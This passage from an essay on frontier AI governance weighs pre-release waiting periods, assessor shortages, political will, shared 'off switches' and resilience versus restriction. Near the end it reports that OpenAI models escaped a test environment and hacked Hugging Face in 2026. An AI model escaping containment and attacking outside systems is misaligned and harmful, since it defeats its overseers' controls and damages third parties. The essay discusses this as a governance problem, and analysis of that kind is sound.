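generations a year. With T at 180, a 90-day wait reduces the number from about 2 to 1.35. If AI systems speed up the work so much that T falls to 30, the same wait reduces it from 12 to 3. The wait therefore matters most in the case Amodei fears, where each model rapidly builds a better one. These figures overstate the delay somewhat, since people and older models can keep working in the meantime.

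The main benefit of a longer wait is that it gives scarce experts more time. A 90-day wait would give the same evaluators more than six times as long with each model as a 14-day wait. But a company could avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which produced a "much more capable" model. To prevent this, the agency would have to measure improvement since the last review, not just since the previous model.

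Waiting could also erode American companies' lead. If the 90-day rule cut their pace by a third and Chinese developers did not slow down, a six-month lead would disappear in 18 months. With a 14-day wait, it would last nearly seven years. Chinese developers would probably slow down too, because they learn from American models. Amodei also wants to keep export controls and limit China's remote access to data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. His plan relies on the chip bottleneck in China to keep American companies ahead while they wait.

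At home, Amodei prefers limits on what models can do to limits on compute. An agency would block a model that passed a dangerous level of ability without matching improvements in safety. This avoids the problem with fixed compute thresholds but makes the plan depend heavily on good tests. He doesn't suggest specific levels. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, asks who will audit the companies' risk reports and what will happen if the tests go badly.

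OpenAI's plan has a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the plan describes how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it describes the assessors and measurements the system would need.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, the Commerce Department would license private organisations to assess developers that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece, argues that too few assessors could have the same effect as a ban. The bill already requires a yearly government study of whether there are enough assessors, which is sensible because the law would make them a new bottleneck.

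### Does design matter while the shortage lasts?

Some people go further and conclude that an institution's design hardly matters until someone removes the bottleneck. Research on poor countries offers some support for this. Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews argued in *Looking Like a State* (2013) that governments often copy the laws and organisation charts of successful states without gaining the ability to do the work. They called this "isomorphic mimicry", after harmless snakes that have evolved to look like venomous ones. Uganda, for instance, had a great deal of corruption even though its anti-corruption laws looked nearly perfect on paper.

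They also described "premature load bearing", in which reformers give a weak organisation so much to do that it loses even the abilities it had. An AI regulator with a hundred new duties and a few dozen specialists would clearly be at risk of this.

Governments borrow from each other when they write AI laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that nearly all of the twenty jurisdictions cover the same four functions in similar words, taken from a few international sources, but differ in almost everything else. For example, only the European Union and South Korea combine a definition based on the model itself with a numerical trigger. The governments may have adapted the borrowed language to their own needs, or they may have copied the easy part and improvised the rest. We can't tell which from the laws alone, because the answer depends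 on whether anybody can enforce them.

Companies can copy forms too. Anthropic has one safety framework for California's law and another policy of its own. thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the regulator and a different one "for real". Companies may have good reasons to keep the two separate, but an evaluator should check which one the engineers use.

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, gives a different reason to doubt institutional design. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) names three limits on any attempt to control frontier development: outsiders can't verify what a developer is doing, countries break agreements that become too burdensome, and AI is too useful for voters to accept lasting restraint. Bank examiners have power because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI company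 that disliked its examiners could move abroad or publish its model.

Koonin's second and third points are serious, but the first is overstated. Koonin writes that a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account". If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, using 2,900 of them for 100 days costs about $21 million, far more than a credit card would normally cover. Frontier companies use far more chips, and data centres of that size are hard to hide.

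Moving abroad may also be harder than Koonin suggests. A company that moved its headquarters to Singapore would lose the licence exemption that American buyers have under the November 2026 chip rule. AI companies don't need a central bank, but they need chips, and the United States could use that need to keep them within reach of its examiners. Nothing comparable would stop a company from publishing its model, and examiners can't recall a model once it is published.

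Both bodies of work support acting before the shortage ends. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock recommended in *Building State Capability* (2017) that officials start with a specific local problem, try small solutions and learn from the results. On this view, an organisation gains ability by doing manageable work, so the choice of its first tasks matters a great deal. Koonin recommends several institutions, including confidential reporting by frontier companies to a government body and public funding for research into how models work internally.

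Institutions also create and relieve shortages. A law that requires outside assessment creates demand for assessors, and a licensing rule can make them scarce if its entry requirements are too high. The EU AI Office's pay scales limit whom it can hire. Even when an institution can't change the supply of a scarce input, it decides how that input is used. Suppose 40 of 400 systems carry serious risks, and 20 examiners can inspect only 100 systems. Inspecting at random will catch about 10 of the 40. A regulator that can identify the riskiest quarter will catch all 40 with the same staff.

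The strong claim therefore holds only for reforms that give an understaffed agency new duties and leave everything else alone.

### Is political will the real bottleneck?

Many people who accept all this still think governments mainly lack the will to act. Chatham House thinks the United States has no reason to limit its AI industry through an international agreement when it could do so through domestic law. It suggests lasting international governance may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing becomes worse for governments than cooperating.

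The claim that weak political will is the bottleneck is hard to test if the only evidence for it is that nothing happened. One can also trace almost any shortage back to a lack of will. For example, a regulator might have too few staff because parliament didn't care enough to fund it properly. Stated this broadly, the claim is nearly always true and doesn't help anyone choose between designs.

A bottleneck argument becomes testable when it predicts what would happen if political agreement were reached. Suppose Congress passed Amodei's plan tomorrow. Waiting periods could begin within weeks, since companies need only refrain from using a model. Reliable limits on dangerous abilities would take longer, because nobody has agreed on the tests or trained enough people to judge them. Political will is therefore the binding constraint on waiting periods, but a lack of knowledge and staff would still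 delay the limits.

*Free to Build* (2026) reports that an early draft of a White House order gave the government 90 days to review new models before release. The administration shelved the draft in May 2026, reportedly after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The order President Trump signed in June asks companies for up to 30 days' early access, but participation is voluntary. A shortage of experts can't easily explain why the review became optional. The administration had been reluctant to do even this much before Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well it could find security flaws, so a shock did change policy, though not by much.

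Restrictions on renting chips took longer. In 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told a United States Studies Centre podcast that there was a "pretty favourable window of opportunity" for cloud companies to check who their customers were and what they were running. The US government didn't restrict large-scale renting to Chinese companies until November 2026. The cloud industry was already concentrated in 2023, so the main obstacle was probably political or legal rather than technical.

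*AI Governance* (2026), a paper from the Technology Policy Institute, disagrees, arguing that the deeper problem is a lack of analytical foundations, since even "AI safety" means at least four different things to different groups. It proposes a permanent research institution to supply those foundations, as RAND did for nuclear strategy. California and New York passed laws on frontier AI without settling what such terms mean, though confused concepts do make laws worse. Better analysis may therefore do more to make such laws effective than to get them passed.

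A better test may come in 2027. Parekh reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and that Democratic senators are preparing a broad AI bill, which would still need the president's signature. If most legislators say they want a law but none passes, the obstacle would be the veto or the details of the bargain. If a law passes and the tests still don't happen, people who blamed only a lack of political will should change their minds.

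A proposal's design can also change how much agreement it needs. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of willing countries. The Institute for Progress proposes setting thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated AI research would be too risky, and moving compute and talent to other work only if companies cross them. Legislators who doubt the danger is real can support such a rule more easily than an immediate slowdown, because they expect it never to take effect.

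Political agreement that comes suddenly may not last. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, therefore want governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development, before they agree to use it. Suppose a crisis produces 12 months of political support, and a worldwide chip registry takes 30 months to build. If governments start building only when the crisis begins, the support will end before the registry is ready. If they have already done 24 months of the work, they can finish with six months to spare. If such a crisis has a 10 percent chance of happening, spending $50 million on preparation is worthwhile as long as having the registry in time would be worth more than $500 million.

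Preparation has its own danger, because a government may use an off switch for purposes that its designers never intended.

### Who holds the switch?

An agency that can stop any large training run could favour companies that support the government or punish those that don't. There is some reason to worry about this, since the US government has relaxed its chip rules as part of trade deals. Amodei wants a defined legal process for blocking a model, to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. Sastry and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve a risky training run.

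Adding keyholders protects against abuse but can cause deadlock. Suppose five governments must all approve each large run, and each wrongly refuses a harmless one 5 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will block 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 percent, of harmless runs. If any three approvals are enough, they will block only about one in a thousand, but three careless governments could let a dangerous run go ahead.

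Licensing can also protect large companies from new competitors, which can't afford lawyers and assessors as easily. The FRONTIER Act and Amodei's plan address this by putting the heaviest duties on the largest companies, but this risks missing a capable newcomer.

Monitoring also puts privacy at risk, because a cloud company that checks for dangerous training may learn its customers' business secrets or personal data. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing, which should spare individuals and most ordinary businesses from these checks. For large users, they recommend methods that reveal how the chips are being used without exposing the data, but these need more research. Until they work, inspectors can't learn enough about what large users are doing without seeing too much of their private data.

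Controls at a single chokepoint can also fail all at once. If every AI chip had the same lock, one flaw could unlock them all or let an attacker shut down data centres around the world. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing the controls regularly, which helps keep the rules current but doesn't prevent a sudden failure. Locks from several makers would be safer but harder to inspect.

### Resilience instead of restriction

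In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these are reasons to prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They think efforts to keep powerful AI in a few hands create single points of failure and are very hard to enforce as models get cheaper to build. They would rather strengthen many separate defences. For example, a request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether it comes from a marketer or a criminal, so email filters and browsers are better places than the model to stop fraud.

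Fraud suits this approach well because defenders see millions of attempts and can learn from each one. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence in general, since some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. A society also can't learn much from a first engineered pandemic that kills a large part of its population.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give people time to adapt. Adoption may still be that slow in hospitals and law firms. But the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 had escaped from a test environment, so they did harm before any customer had adopted them. Better security at Hugging Face or better controls inside OpenAI might have stopped them.

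Resilience sometimes depends on chokepoints too. Koonin recommends resilience as a more realistic aim than preventing dangerous AI. One of Koonin's examples is that companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for the genetic sequences of dangerous germs. This works because an attacker may need one of those companies. Koonin also warns that AI is weakening this safeguard by helping people design sequences that screening doesn't detect.

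For the worst risks, a government has good reason to use both restrictions and resilience measures. Limits on chips or waiting periods can give defenders a few months, but these help little unless someone uses them to fix software or improve the screening of DNA orders. Resilience also requires experts, and in far more places than restrictions do. Hospitals, banks and power companies would all have to recruit security specialists, often in competition with the same AI companies that regulators already struggle to outbid.
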